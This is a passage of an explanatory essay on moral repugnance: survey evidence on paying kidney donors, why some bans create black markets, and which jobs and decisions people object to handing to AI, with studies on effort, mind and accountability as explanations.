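*Paying for Kidneys?* repeated the exercise in 2017 with 2,666 people who matched the American population by sex, age, race and education. Each person considered one system of paying donors and said, for each of five levels of kidney supply, whether they preferred it to the existing system. The lowest level added no transplants, and the highest provided a kidney for everyone who needed one.

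| Who pays the donor | Support with no extra transplants | Support if every patient gets a kidney |
|---|---|---|
| A public agency | 64% | 77% |
| The patient | 49% | 63% |

Support rose by about 2.6 percentage points for each ten-point increase in transplants. Making the patient pay reduced support by about 15 points, which only an increase of more than 50 points in transplants would offset. It made no meaningful difference whether donors received $30,000 or $100,000, or whether they received cash or benefits such as tax credits and tuition vouchers. Most of these respondents accepted payment itself but disliked a system in which patients had to buy their own kidneys, which they thought would be unfair to other patients. A legislator could address that objection by keeping the payments to donors but having someone other than the patient fund them.

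Individual views varied widely around the averages. About 46% favoured payment at every level of supply, and another 18% opposed it at first but came to favour it once the gain in transplants was large enough. A further 21% opposed payment at every level, even when everyone who needed a kidney would get one, so their opposition on this question did not depend on the consequences.

Because the questions were hypothetical, the researchers added a test with real money. They offered most participants an extra dollar for letting the researchers donate a dollar to a foundation that supports compensating donors. Of the people who had always opposed payment, 21.4% accepted, compared with 42.9% of the rest. Many of the firm opponents therefore gave up money rather than help a cause they rejected, although most of the other participants also declined.

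### Why some bans hold and others produce black markets

Turning an objection into law does not necessarily stop the practice. In *Moral Economics*, Roth compares hired killers with heroin dealers. American law punishes both severely, but murder for hire is very rare, while overdoses kill far more Americans than murderers do. Stanford's *What happens when markets collide with morality?* reports that more than 40 percent of federal prisoners are serving drug-related sentences.

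Roth explains the difference by who wants the transaction and who supports the ban. A hired killing has an unwilling victim, and almost everyone thinks the killer belongs in prison. Drug buyers and sellers both want the sale, so neither has a reason to report it, and the public is less united about punishing them. When the parties want to trade and enough other people don't mind, a ban tends to leave the trade to criminals. The United States banned alcohol sales in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933, after bootlegging and organised crime had flourished. Patients who cannot find a kidney legally sometimes buy one on the black market and have the surgery outside well-equipped hospitals.

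The comparison cannot show how much the ban on murder achieves, because few people would hire a killer even if it were legal. A black market doesn't prove that a ban has failed. In *The Economist reviews Moral Economics* (2026), Roth quotes a review that draws two principles from the book. Bans never fully work, because motivated people find ways around them, but they generally make the market smaller. Heroin would be cheaper and easier to buy if it were legal, though it might also be safer. Whether the ban or the market does more harm depends on the case.

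Bans also affect people unequally. Wealthy couples in Spain or France who want a surrogate can fly to California, where surrogacy is legal. A law meant to protect vulnerable people may therefore mostly restrict those who cannot afford to travel.

If bans need public support, it matters whether the public shares the objections behind them. Roth and Wang's survey of about 500 or more people in each of four countries suggests that it often does not. At least three-quarters of respondents in every country supported legal kidney exchange, even though the survey described an exchange between a couple from a rich country and a poorer Filipino couple. Smaller majorities supported legal surrogacy, including in Spain and Germany, which ban it. But most people in the United States and the Philippines, where prostitution is illegal, wanted it to stay that way. Germans favoured legal prostitution, and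 Spaniards were about evenly divided.

Roth and Wang checked two explanations for the unpopular bans. The first is that a committed minority may prevail, as Roth believes it does over payment for kidneys. But opponents of surrogacy and kidney exchange did not hold their views more strongly than supporters did. In the United States, 83% of those who favoured legal kidney exchange felt strongly about it, compared with 61% of those who opposed it. The second is that the bans may be left over from a time when most people agreed with them. If so, younger people should favour legalisation more than older people, but they did not. Roth and Wang suggest looking at organised groups with professional or religious interests, which can influence a law that most voters never think about, but their survey did not test that idea.

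People were more likely to support a practice if their own country allowed it, by about 19 percentage points for surrogacy and 11 for kidney exchange. Living under a law may make people more comfortable with what it permits, or countries with more permissive people may pass more permissive laws, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How fast limits move, and whether they move back

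Specific information has the best experimental support of the ways to move a limit, because researchers assigned it at random and compared the results. A few minutes of reading moved support for organ payments by 20 points. But the experiments recorded opinions straight after the reading, and such a quick change may soon fade. It has not yet changed the law, and American donors still cannot legally receive payment.

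Redesign took a few years. Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver worked out how to organise kidney exchange on a large scale in the early 2000s, and Congress had settled its legal status by the end of 2007. Kidney exchange could be accepted that quickly because nobody had to give up the belief that kidneys should not be for sale. That acceptance is fragile because it depends on people continuing to see exchange as something other than trade, and European regulators who compared global kidney exchange to trafficking did not see it that way.

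The evidence for reframing is weaker, and reframing has worked more slowly. Life insurance took much of the nineteenth century to become respectable, and we can't tell whether it would have done so without the insurable interest rules. The reframing has lasted, but only for policies that look like provision for someone's family.

Laws can change suddenly, and the change may alter attitudes as well as reflect them. In 1824 British anatomists could legally dissect only the bodies of executed murderers, and they relied on grave robbers for the rest. An editorial in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued that this policy sustained public prejudice against dissection. The Anatomy Act of 1832 greatly enlarged the legal supply. Attitudes took much longer to change, but museums around the world now exhibit dissected bodies to large crowds.

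The direction of legal change across countries depends on the practice. *Understanding Repugnance* reports that about half of the countries with abortion laws in 1960 banned abortion or allowed it only to save the mother's life, compared with a quarter of countries in 2015. Over the same period, the share of countries with any law on prostitution rose from about 10% to almost 60%, but the proportion of those laws that prohibited it stayed at roughly 60%. Richer countries tended to have more permissive abortion laws, though religion and women's rights also affected the pattern.

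Laws can also move back within a few years. Portugal decriminalised the possession of small amounts of drugs in 2001, Oregon followed in 2020 and British Columbia in 2023. Roth told Thought Economics that by 2024 all three were revising or reversing their policies, because drug use had become very visible and treatment had not kept up. Voters had accepted the change in principle but judged it by what they saw on the street.

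Some opponents of a practice may still object to it after it succeeds. In the 1970s the biologist James Watson warned Congress that in vitro fertilisation, which creates embryos outside the body, would cause political and moral chaos. The first baby conceived this way was born in 1978, and millions more had followed by 2010, when Robert Edwards won a Nobel prize for developing the technique. The Vatican's spokesman on bioethics called the award "completely out of order", because clinics create embryos that they never implant. The births of healthy children had eased fears about the technique's effects, but did not resolve this objection to the treatment of embryos.

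## Which tasks do people want kept from machines that do them better?

Nobody has decades of experience with machine priests or judges, as people had with in vitro fertilisation by 2010, so researchers have to ask people to imagine them. Friis and Riley asked Americans about 940 occupations. Other researchers have asked about particular uses of AI, in the United States and elsewhere, and the results are not always consistent.

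### 940 occupations, rated twice

Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person rated ten randomly chosen occupations, producing 23,570 ratings. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), participants read each job's title and a standard description from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They then said whether AI, with its current capabilities, should help workers with the job's core tasks (augmentation) or do those tasks instead of them (automation). Finally, they rated their support again for an imagined AI that was better and cheaper.

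Majorities supported automating 30.0% of the occupations with AI as it was, and 58.3% with the imagined AI, which was better and cheaper. Both figures have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The increase covers more than 260 occupations, and the people who changed their minds about those jobs had objected because of performance or cost. The survey cannot separate the two because it changed both at once. A job may also count among the 58.3% even though nearly half of the people who rated it still want a human to do it.

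To identify objections of principle, Friis and Riley asked participants to respond to seven statements about each occupation. One was that machines should never be allowed to do the job, however far AI advances. Another was about feeling betrayed on learning that AI was used in the job. They averaged each person's responses into a repugnance score from 1 to 7, then averaged these scores for each occupation.

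An occupation's average score depends partly on who happened to rate it, so the researchers also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each occupation, a range that allows for this chance variation. They classed a job as morally repugnant to automate if the whole interval lay above 4, the neutral midpoint of the scale, as permissible if it lay below 4, and as ambivalent if it included 4. Roth's blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* lists the highest and lowest scores.

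| Highest scores | | Lowest scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

About 12% of the occupations, or roughly 110, met the test for moral repugnance. They include funeral directors, artists and athletes. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the jobs in this group tend to involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. Athletes seem out of place among carers, but the objection to replacing them is easy to understand, because people still watch sprinters even though motorcycles have been faster for over a century.

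### The jobs in between

About 42% of occupations lacked majority support for automation, even by the imagined AI. If that group includes all of the protected 12%, it leaves around 30% of occupations that people neither accept handing to machines nor rule out handing over. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article about the survey, gives nuclear power reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers as examples of jobs for which technical advances alone were not enough to gain public support.

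People probably hesitate over these jobs for different reasons. Someone asked to imagine a flawless AI running a nuclear reactor may not quite believe in it and may answer with an accident in mind. Their objection would still be about performance, even though the question asked them to assume the AI was flawless. Few people worry about a catastrophe at a bakery, so those who want a human baker may value the craft or the baker's livelihood.

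Some jobs may also be classed as ambivalent because too few people rated them. The survey had 23,570 ratings for 940 occupations, or about 25 each. Suppose the scores for a job typically differ from their average by 1.5 points. With 25 ratings, the confidence interval then extends about 0.6 points on either side, so the job would count as repugnant only if its average were at least about 4.6. With 100 ratings, 4.3 would be enough. A larger survey would therefore probably move some ambivalent jobs into another class, and the protected share could rise above 12% without anybody changing their mind. Small differences in the ranking, such as the 0.02 points between therapists and administrative law judges, are meaningless, but the difference between clergy and file clerks is far too large to be due to chance.

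### Helping a worker and replacing one

People object much less to AI that helps a worker than to AI that replaces one. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* reports support for augmentation at 94% with current AI and nearly 96% with the advanced version. The repugnance scale does not separate help from replacement cleanly, since people can feel betrayed by AI "being used" in a job even if a human still does most of it. A parent might be happy for a nursery to plan its menus with AI but upset to learn that a chatbot wrote the daily note about her son.

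Public resistance to AI also protects some workers more than others. Friis and Riley found that the occupations in which people resist AI tend to pay more and to employ disproportionate numbers of White workers and women. They conclude that this resistance may reinforce economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between men and women. There are exceptions, such as childcare, which is badly paid, but a company that automated only where the public approved would still tend to replace lower-paid workers first. Respondents need not have wanted this outcome, because they judged each job separately and may never have thought about who holds it.

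### Do people object to the task or to AI?

Scores that range from 2.17 to 5.91 suggest that people judge AI job by job. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues argue in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* that much opposition comes instead from a general moral attitude to AI, which people apply to whatever use they are asked about.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* began with 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, and found that headlines about AI used moral language about as much as those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. An earlier abstract of the paper adds that moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Headlines are only indirect evidence of public opinion, because editors choose the words and often write about scandals.

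The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about AI-generated art, chatbots, AI legal tools and AI romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed a given application outright. Most opponents were consequence-insensitive, saying their view would not change even if the application proved beneficial. They also tended to regard a little of the practice as no more acceptable than a lot, and to think it wrong everywhere, not just in their own society. Psychologists treat all three as signs of a moral conviction. According to another version of the abstract, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits when they judged art, companions and legal tools, which leaves chatbots as the exception.

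These results are closer to Friis and Riley's than they first appear. If 44% of people oppose a use and most of them would not change their minds, between 22% and 44% of the public oppose it on principle. If only 6% oppose a use, just 3% or 4% might do so on principle. In both studies, most people accept most uses, and a minority refuses some of them whatever the benefits.

The argument for a general attitude relies on a statistical model similar to the factor analysis that Leuker and her colleagues applied to 51 disputed transactions. Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues found that a single underlying factor explained attitudes better than separate concerns about each application did. A person who condemns AI art is also likely to condemn AI companions and AI legal advice, although the possible harms are quite different.

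The task still matters. A single factor describes how people differ, whereas Friis and Riley's ranking describes how jobs differ. In an arithmetic test, one measure of ability may explain most of the differences between pupils, yet nearly all of them find long division harder than addition. Similarly, people may largely agree on which tasks are most troubling to give to a machine but disagree about where to start objecting. One person might refuse only a machine priest, another might refuse the priest, the therapist and the illustrator, and a third might refuse nothing. The range from 6% to 44% also shows that the application makes a large difference. So does *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026), in which people's perceptions of 100 uses predicted most of the variation in how acceptable they found them.

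Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues also found that people with a moral objection to AI usually gave practical reasons for it. The researchers suspect that the moral reaction comes first and the reasons follow. That may be true of many people, but a single factor in a survey can't show which came first. A person can also sincerely hold both kinds of objection, as Holmes did about Gemini's fan letter. Refuting the practical objection doesn't show that it was a pretext.

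### Principled opposition to one military use

A study of military AI separates the general attitude from the specific objection more clearly. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. In three of them, AI did not apply lethal force:

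- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications

The other three were connected with killing:

- identifying possible targets for air strikes
- suggesting ways to attack during combat
- detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention

In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones and the fully autonomous weapon lowest, but the weapon's average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Jungherr and his colleagues had described it as a defence system, and they expect more opposition to an offensive weapon.

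They also asked respondents whether they agreed with three statements of principle, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed strongly were no less supportive of the six uses taken together than people who did not. By far the best predictor of overall support was whether a person thought AI was good for society, followed by how willing they were to see their country use force. When the researchers looked at the autonomous weapon alone, however, people who agreed strongly with the principles were clearly less supportive of it. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned analyses. The result still makes sense, because believing that a machine must not decide to kill doesn't give someone a reason to object to a machine that reads satellite photographs.

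People's general opinion of AI affects how they rate all six uses, and the principle about killing also affects ratings of the one use that violates it. The general opinion involves more than fear, since respondents who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people who consider AI dangerous also consider it powerful and want their own army to have it.

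### The same occupations in twenty countries

Friis and Riley's respondents were all American. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. The countries include Brazil, India, Japan, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The paper first appeared in 2024, so its data predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

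Participants rated how far a good member of each occupation should have each of eight traits, such as warmth, sincerity, fairness and competence, and how far AI, at its full potential, could display the same traits. Then they rated how much they feared AI in each occupation. Dong and her colleagues predicted that fear would depend on the mismatch between the first two sets of ratings. Suppose someone thinks that care workers must be warm, that managers need only be competent, and that AI can be competent but never warm. The researchers would expect her to fear an AI care worker more than an AI manager.

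The prediction held for individuals and also helped to explain differences between countries. According to *Fears about artificial intelligence*, a summary of the study, fear was higher in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, especially of AI judges and doctors, and lower in Japan, China and Turkey. If repugnance follows the same pattern, Friis and Riley's survey would probably find fewer protected jobs in Japan than it did in America. But fear differs from repugnance. A defendant may fear an AI judge only because it might get his case wrong, which is an objection to its performance.

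The trait ratings make it harder to separate objections about performance from objections of principle. An objection to a machine that lacks warmth should fade if machines become warm, so in one sense it is about performance. But people who require a religious worker to be sincere may believe that no technical progress could make a machine so, even if its sermons were indistinguishable from a believer's. Dong and her colleagues cite earlier research in which people in Japan and Singapore doubted the credibility of AI preachers' faith. Americans, by comparison, worried that a medical AI would overlook what was unusual about them as patients. A longer record of accurate diagnoses could settle the worry about medical AI, but a better record of preaching would hardly settle doubts about faith. The results are also correlations, and people who already dread an AI judge may rate AI as unfair because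 of that dread.

A person's country is a poor guide to what they object to, at least where military AI is concerned. Jungherr and his colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI, and the rest was between people in the same country. This is compatible with Dong and colleagues' finding that countries differed far more than individual variation alone would produce. With hundreds of respondents per country, a small difference between national averages is easy to distinguish from chance, even though two neighbours may disagree much more than the average German and the average Spaniard.

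### Tasks within a job

A job title covers many tasks, and people may feel differently about each. A childcare worker comforts a crying toddler, but also fills in attendance forms and orders nappies. A nursery cannot tell from a repugnance score of 5.86 for the whole occupation whether parents would mind a machine ordering the nappies.

Americans' willingness to give AI a role varies widely by task. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, in which 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that in the same survey, 66% wanted no role for AI in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 60% wanted none in decisions about governing the country. By contrast, 74%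 accepted at least a small role in weather forecasting and 66% in developing new medicines.

The figure on faith fits the clergy's place at the top of Friis and Riley's ranking. Yet churchgoers, who have more at stake than the general public, are much less united about sermon preparation, one of the clergy's main tasks. In a September 2025 Lifeway Research survey of 1,200 American Protestant churchgoers, 44% approved of pastors using AI to help prepare sermons and 43% opposed it, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*. Opposition is weaker here probably because the pastor still chooses what to preach and delivers the sermon.

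Fraud investigation shows a similar gap. Friis and Riley use the term "moral friction zones" for work that AI could do but people do not want it to do, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute gives fraud examiners as an example. In the Pew survey, however, 70% wanted AI to play at least a small role in searching for financial crimes, and the same share wanted this for fraud in claims for government benefits. A fraud examiner both searches through millions of transactions and decides whether to accuse somebody, which are different tasks. Mental health is less clear. Marriage and family therapists have the third-highest repugnance score, but 46% of Pew's respondents accepted at least a small role for AI in supporting people's mental health.

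Some of these gaps come from differences between the surveys' questions. Pew's respondents could choose a small role for AI, which leaves room for a human in charge, while Friis and Riley asked about automating the core of the job. Pew also did not ask people to imagine a better AI, so some of the 73% who rejected religious advice from AI may have been thinking of a chatbot that misquotes scripture.

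People who use AI at work make even finer distinctions. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they would or wouldn't give to generative AI, and why. In many answers, participants accepted one task but refused a closely related one. One lecturer would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer would have it make infographics but not pictures of products for sale, since customers need to trust what they see. Another participant would use it to extend an existing promotional image but not to generate a complete show poster, which she felt would take away the integrity of art. Downes and colleagues conclude that people rely on simple rules about kinds of task, and combine practical reasons with ethical ones.

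These participants were deciding about their own work, so their refusals are not necessarily repugnance in Roth's sense. The lecturer may not mind if a colleague uses AI to write a lecture. But a survey that asked only whether AI should replace lecturers or marketers would miss all three examples.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues ranked 844 tasks by how much workers wanted AI agents to automate them. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues asked 202 workers to rate how pointless 171 workplace tasks seemed, using a scale based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". They argue that research on whole occupations misses how much the meaning of work varies between tasks in the same job.

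Workers and the public can easily disagree about whether to hand a task to a machine. A social worker might be glad to let a machine write her case reports, while the families in those reports want a person to have thought about them. Workers can also want to keep a task that the public would hand over. Biostatisticians have one of the lowest repugnance scores in Friis and Riley's survey, but some of them presumably enjoy their work.

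### From stated attitudes to behaviour

Riley warns that the answers are hypothetical. Respondents did not have to say whether they would accept the automation of their own occupation, and *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* reports his warning that people may be less comfortable once it starts happening. The 58% could therefore overstate how much automation the public would tolerate, while the 12% could be too high if people grew used to machines in roles they had found unthinkable. Respondents may also have pictured different things, since an AI childcare worker could be a robot that changes nappies or a tablet beside a cot.

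What people do with AI can differ greatly from what they say they want from it. *Future of Work with AI Agents* compared workers' wishes with records of how people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use. Those workers may still have been sincere, since they may have lacked access to Claude or it may have been bad at their tasks. Usage figures are therefore a poor measure of which tasks people are happy to hand over.

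Moral objections predict behaviour to some extent. Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues invited participants from two of their surveys back 75 and 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. AI use was 42% lower for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) increase in a person's earlier moralization score. This is a large effect, and in one group it lasted more than a year and a half. People who reported a moral objection were willing to give up a benefit for it. But declining to use AI, like declining to eat horse meat, does not show that a person wants to stop anybody else from doing so.

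*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes an experiment, registered in May 2026, that comes closer to testing that. The researchers planned to assign about 1,500 Americans to consider either AI judges or autonomous weapons, with or without a human who can override each decision. Participants would first choose between the human system and an AI system that performs equally well. The researchers would then raise the AI's advantage in steps from 1% to as much as 100%, separately for performance, equal treatment and cost, to find the point at which each person accepts it. Anyone who refuses at every step on every measure would count as a "never-switcher". The experiment would show how much better a machine has to be before people accept it, whereas Friis and Riley could only compare current AI with a single imagined one. It would also separate the effect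 of quality from that of price.

Participants can then change a $100 donation to an organisation that campaigns against AI in the area they considered. They earn the largest bonus, 75 cents, if they leave the donation alone, and nothing if they double or cancel it. Someone who opposes AI judges therefore has to give up bonus money to increase the donation. But the bonus is small, and only one randomly chosen participant's decision takes effect, so even a mild objection might be enough to make someone pay.

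## Why does it matter who does the task if the result is as good?

Someone who turns down a machine that works as well as a person must care about something besides the result. Psychologists have mostly studied two explanations. One is that people show they care by making an effort, and the other is that some tasks need somebody who can think and feel. A third, less studied explanation is that people want someone who can be held accountable for what happened.

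### Effort as evidence of care

In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) asked British participants what they thought of people who used tools such as ChatGPT for various tasks. The paper reports six preregistered studies with 3,935 participants. An earlier preprint with the same title reported five studies with 3,649 participants.

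Some of the tasks were practical, such as writing computer code, a daily schedule or a dinner recipe. Others were socio-relational, meaning their point lies partly in a relationship between people, such as writing a love letter, an apology or wedding vows. Participants often thought less of people who used AI, and the effect was strongest for the socio-relational tasks. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, a summary from the research project, reports that participants saw someone who used AI for a personal message as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. They also thought less of the message itself.

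In *Using AI for apologies could cause ‘Canadian Sorry’ to lose its soul*, Gonzales describes how Claessens and his colleagues tested whether people would be more forgiving of someone who asked AI only for ideas and feedback, did the writing personally and was open about all of it. For code and recipes, participants thought this person had made less effort but no longer thought them less warm or moral. For love letters, vows and apologies, participants still rated the person as less moral, less warm and less authentic than someone who had not used AI.

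The researchers conclude that people value effort both for its own sake and as a sign of how much someone cares. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) makes the same argument using the idea of an honest signal, which is one that is difficult to fake. A man is more likely to spend an evening writing a letter of apology if he is sorry. If he can get a moving letter from a chatbot in ten seconds whether or not he is sorry, the letter no longer helps the reader judge his sincerity. Better chatbots make this worse, because fewer people will send the kind of clumsy letter that only a sincere person would have struggled over.

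If effort is what matters, people should also mind when a friend helps to write the message. VICE's *Your friends will hate you if you use AI to write texts* describes a study of messages between friends in which participants responded badly both when the sender had drafted the message with AI and when the sender had drafted it with another friend.

Effort explains the results of a workplace study less well. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that 1,215 participants read about employees who got help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. Participants rated the employees who used AI as lazier and less competent than both other groups, so it mattered where the help came from. They may have assumed that AI saves more work than a colleague does, in which case effort could still explain the result, or they may simply dislike AI.

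People who ask AI for advice on communicating with others can instead see someone else's use of it as a sign of effort, as most of those interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) did. One woman who found out that her mother had consulted AI about how to talk to her said she almost wanted to cry because her mother "was working so hard to get closer to me". The interviews involved few people, all of whom had used AI this way, so they are weak evidence of how common this reaction is. But the mother's case fits the idea that effort matters, because she had used AI to put more thought into the relationship, whereas somebody who has AI write his vows appears to be putting in less.

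*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), which analyses accounts of people using AI in their romantic relationships, comes to a similar conclusion. Some partners were reassured that the sender had tried to get a message right, but far more reacted badly. Their reactions seemed to depend less on the AI than on whether they saw its use as care or as handing off something the sender should have said themselves.

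Effort explains much less about why people object to machines making decisions. A defendant wants a judge to read the file carefully but doesn't need proof that the judge likes him. Yet administrative law judges rank just below therapists among the jobs Americans least want machines to take over, so people must have another reason for objecting.

### The missing mind

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) proposed that people want a moral decision to come from a complete mind. They divided the mind into agency, which is the ability to think, plan and act on intentions, and experience, which is the ability to feel, for example, pain, fear or compassion. They expected people to grant machines some agency but almost no experience.

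They ran nine studies, nearly all with online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of the studies, each participant read about a decision made by either a human or a computer, and rated how acceptable it was for that human or computer to make it. The table gives average ratings from five of the studies, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
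| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, but the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In the last row, participants knew that the machine had chosen well and that the child had recovered, but they still preferred the doctor. This rules out the simple explanation that they objected to the machine because they expected it to choose badly. A machine whose patient recovered scored slightly lower than a doctor whose patient died, although the two ratings come from separate studies with somewhat different descriptions.

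Participants also rated the deciders' minds, giving the parole computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, and the human panel 3.88 and 3.70. Bigman and Gray then used a mediation analysis, a statistical estimate of how far one difference can be explained by another. In five studies and a replication, the ratings of mind accounted for some or all of the gap in acceptability. The kind of mind that mattered varied. When the child recovered, only agency helped to explain why people preferred the doctor. As in Dong and colleagues' survey, dislike of the machine may have affected the ratings.

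A more direct test is to change how much the machine seems to feel. In one study, some participants heard the medical computer describe its emotions in an expressive voice, while others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. Participants rated the emotional computer only slightly more acceptable, at 2.43 against 2.29, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against the theory, because few participants believed the computer. They rated its capacity for experience at only 1.95 out of 5. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine that seems to have feelings may also be unsettling, which could cancel out any benefit.

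A higher success rate had a large effect, but only when people compared the doctor and the computer directly. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate rose to 95%, 72% chose it, so much of the objection was about performance. The other 28% still chose the doctor, who would fail five times as often. In a further study, each participant saw only one of the two deciders and learned its success rate along with the 75% average for doctors. The higher rate made no measurable difference to how acceptable people found either one. Friis and Riley's survey made the comparison explicit, which may be one reason so many respondents changed their minds.

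Bigman and Gray tested only moral decisions, so people might also be averse to machines choosing a mortgage or a bus route.

### The same words from a person and from a machine

Participants in these scenarios had to imagine everything, a weakness that later research on empathy avoids. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) had 6,282 people in nine studies describe an emotional situation from their own lives and then read a supportive reply. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that theirs came from a human. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive, and it made them feel better. Participants who suspected, without being prompted, that their supposed human author had used AI rated the reply lower.

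*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that participants rated replies that showed understanding of their feelings almost the same whether the replies were labelled as human or AI. The label made a difference when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern. This is roughly what Bigman and Gray's theory would predict, since people think a machine can work out that somebody is sad but doubt that it can be sad with them.

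Participants could also choose between an immediate reply from AI and a slower one from a human, and many waited for the human. Some chose to wait even when a person would only read what they had written and not reply. Those participants cannot have been waiting for a better-worded reply. They may have wanted someone to feel something or to spend time reading, so their choice is consistent with both explanations, that AI lacks a mind and that it makes no effort.

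*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that even people who rate AI's replies higher often still choose a human, so better writing doesn't explain their choice. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people tend to rate AI's empathic writing above that of humans when they judge the words alone, but give it lower ratings when they think it comes from AI.

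### Enforcing a rule and making one

A machine's lack of feelings can also count in its favour. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguish deciding what is right from moral compliance, which is checking that a company follows rules somebody else has set. An example is checking that a clothing company's suppliers don't use forced labour.

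In the first four experiments, participants read about a company that gave this job either to an AI system or to one of its executives. They rated companies that used the AI more favourably. In the third experiment, which concerned a bank, participants rated how appropriate the arrangement was and how willing they were to bank there. The combined score was 5.24 out of 7 for the AI version and 4.21 for the human version. Participants also thought the AI was less likely to have ulterior motives, such as protecting its own bonus.

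The fourth experiment tested this explanation by telling some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit ahead of ethics. If the AI's advantage came from its apparent lack of ulterior motives, this information should have reduced that advantage. Participants became much less willing to buy from the company in both cases, but the gap between the AI and the executive stayed about the same. However, participants still suspected the executive of worse motives than the AI, so the test did not remove the difference in suspected motives as intended.

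The last experiment compared the two kinds of task directly. In it, 302 Americans rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 46.9 among those who read about enforcing existing rules and 34.5 among those who read about deciding what the rules should be. So people accepted AI more readily as an enforcer, but they did not prefer it to a human, since 46.9 is too close to the midpoint to distinguish from an even split. In the earlier experiments, the human was an executive with a financial reason to ignore wrongdoing, and many people would prefer almost any alternative to that.

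These results limit how far machines' lack of a mind can explain people's objections to them. People may want a judge who can feel compassion when the judge has discretion over a sentence, but care less about compassion when the only question is whether someone broke a clear rule.

### Someone to answer for it

A person who makes a bad decision can explain it, apologise and be dismissed. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that when something goes wrong, people want to question someone and hold that person responsible, which is difficult if an AI system made the decision and nobody can explain how it did so.

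A machine can produce the words of an apology, but they have little consequence. *Beyond Bullshit*, a paper on chatbot apologies, gives the example of a user who tells Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer it gave cost him $130. Copilot replies that it is "really sorry to hear that" and offers to look into the matter. It has no money to repay him with and no job to lose. The reply doesn't even admit fault, since someone who had no part in the mistake could say the same thing.

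The evidence that answerability affects people's judgements is weaker than the evidence for effort or mind. In one of Bigman and Gray's studies, 100 people chose who should decide on the child's surgery. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer, so most accepted the machine's involvement as long as a doctor had the final say. But a doctor offers compassion and judgement as well as someone to blame, and these choices do not show which of the three mattered to people.

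An experiment could separate the effect of answerability from the effect of having a human mind involved in the decision. The machine would decide every case, but researchers would tell only some participants that a named official must defend its decisions and will be dismissed if they prove unjustified. If those participants found the arrangement more acceptable, answerability would matter in its own right. Giving a human the power to override the machine, as Chan and Kurtis plan to do, would not settle the question, because it also puts a human mind back into the decision.

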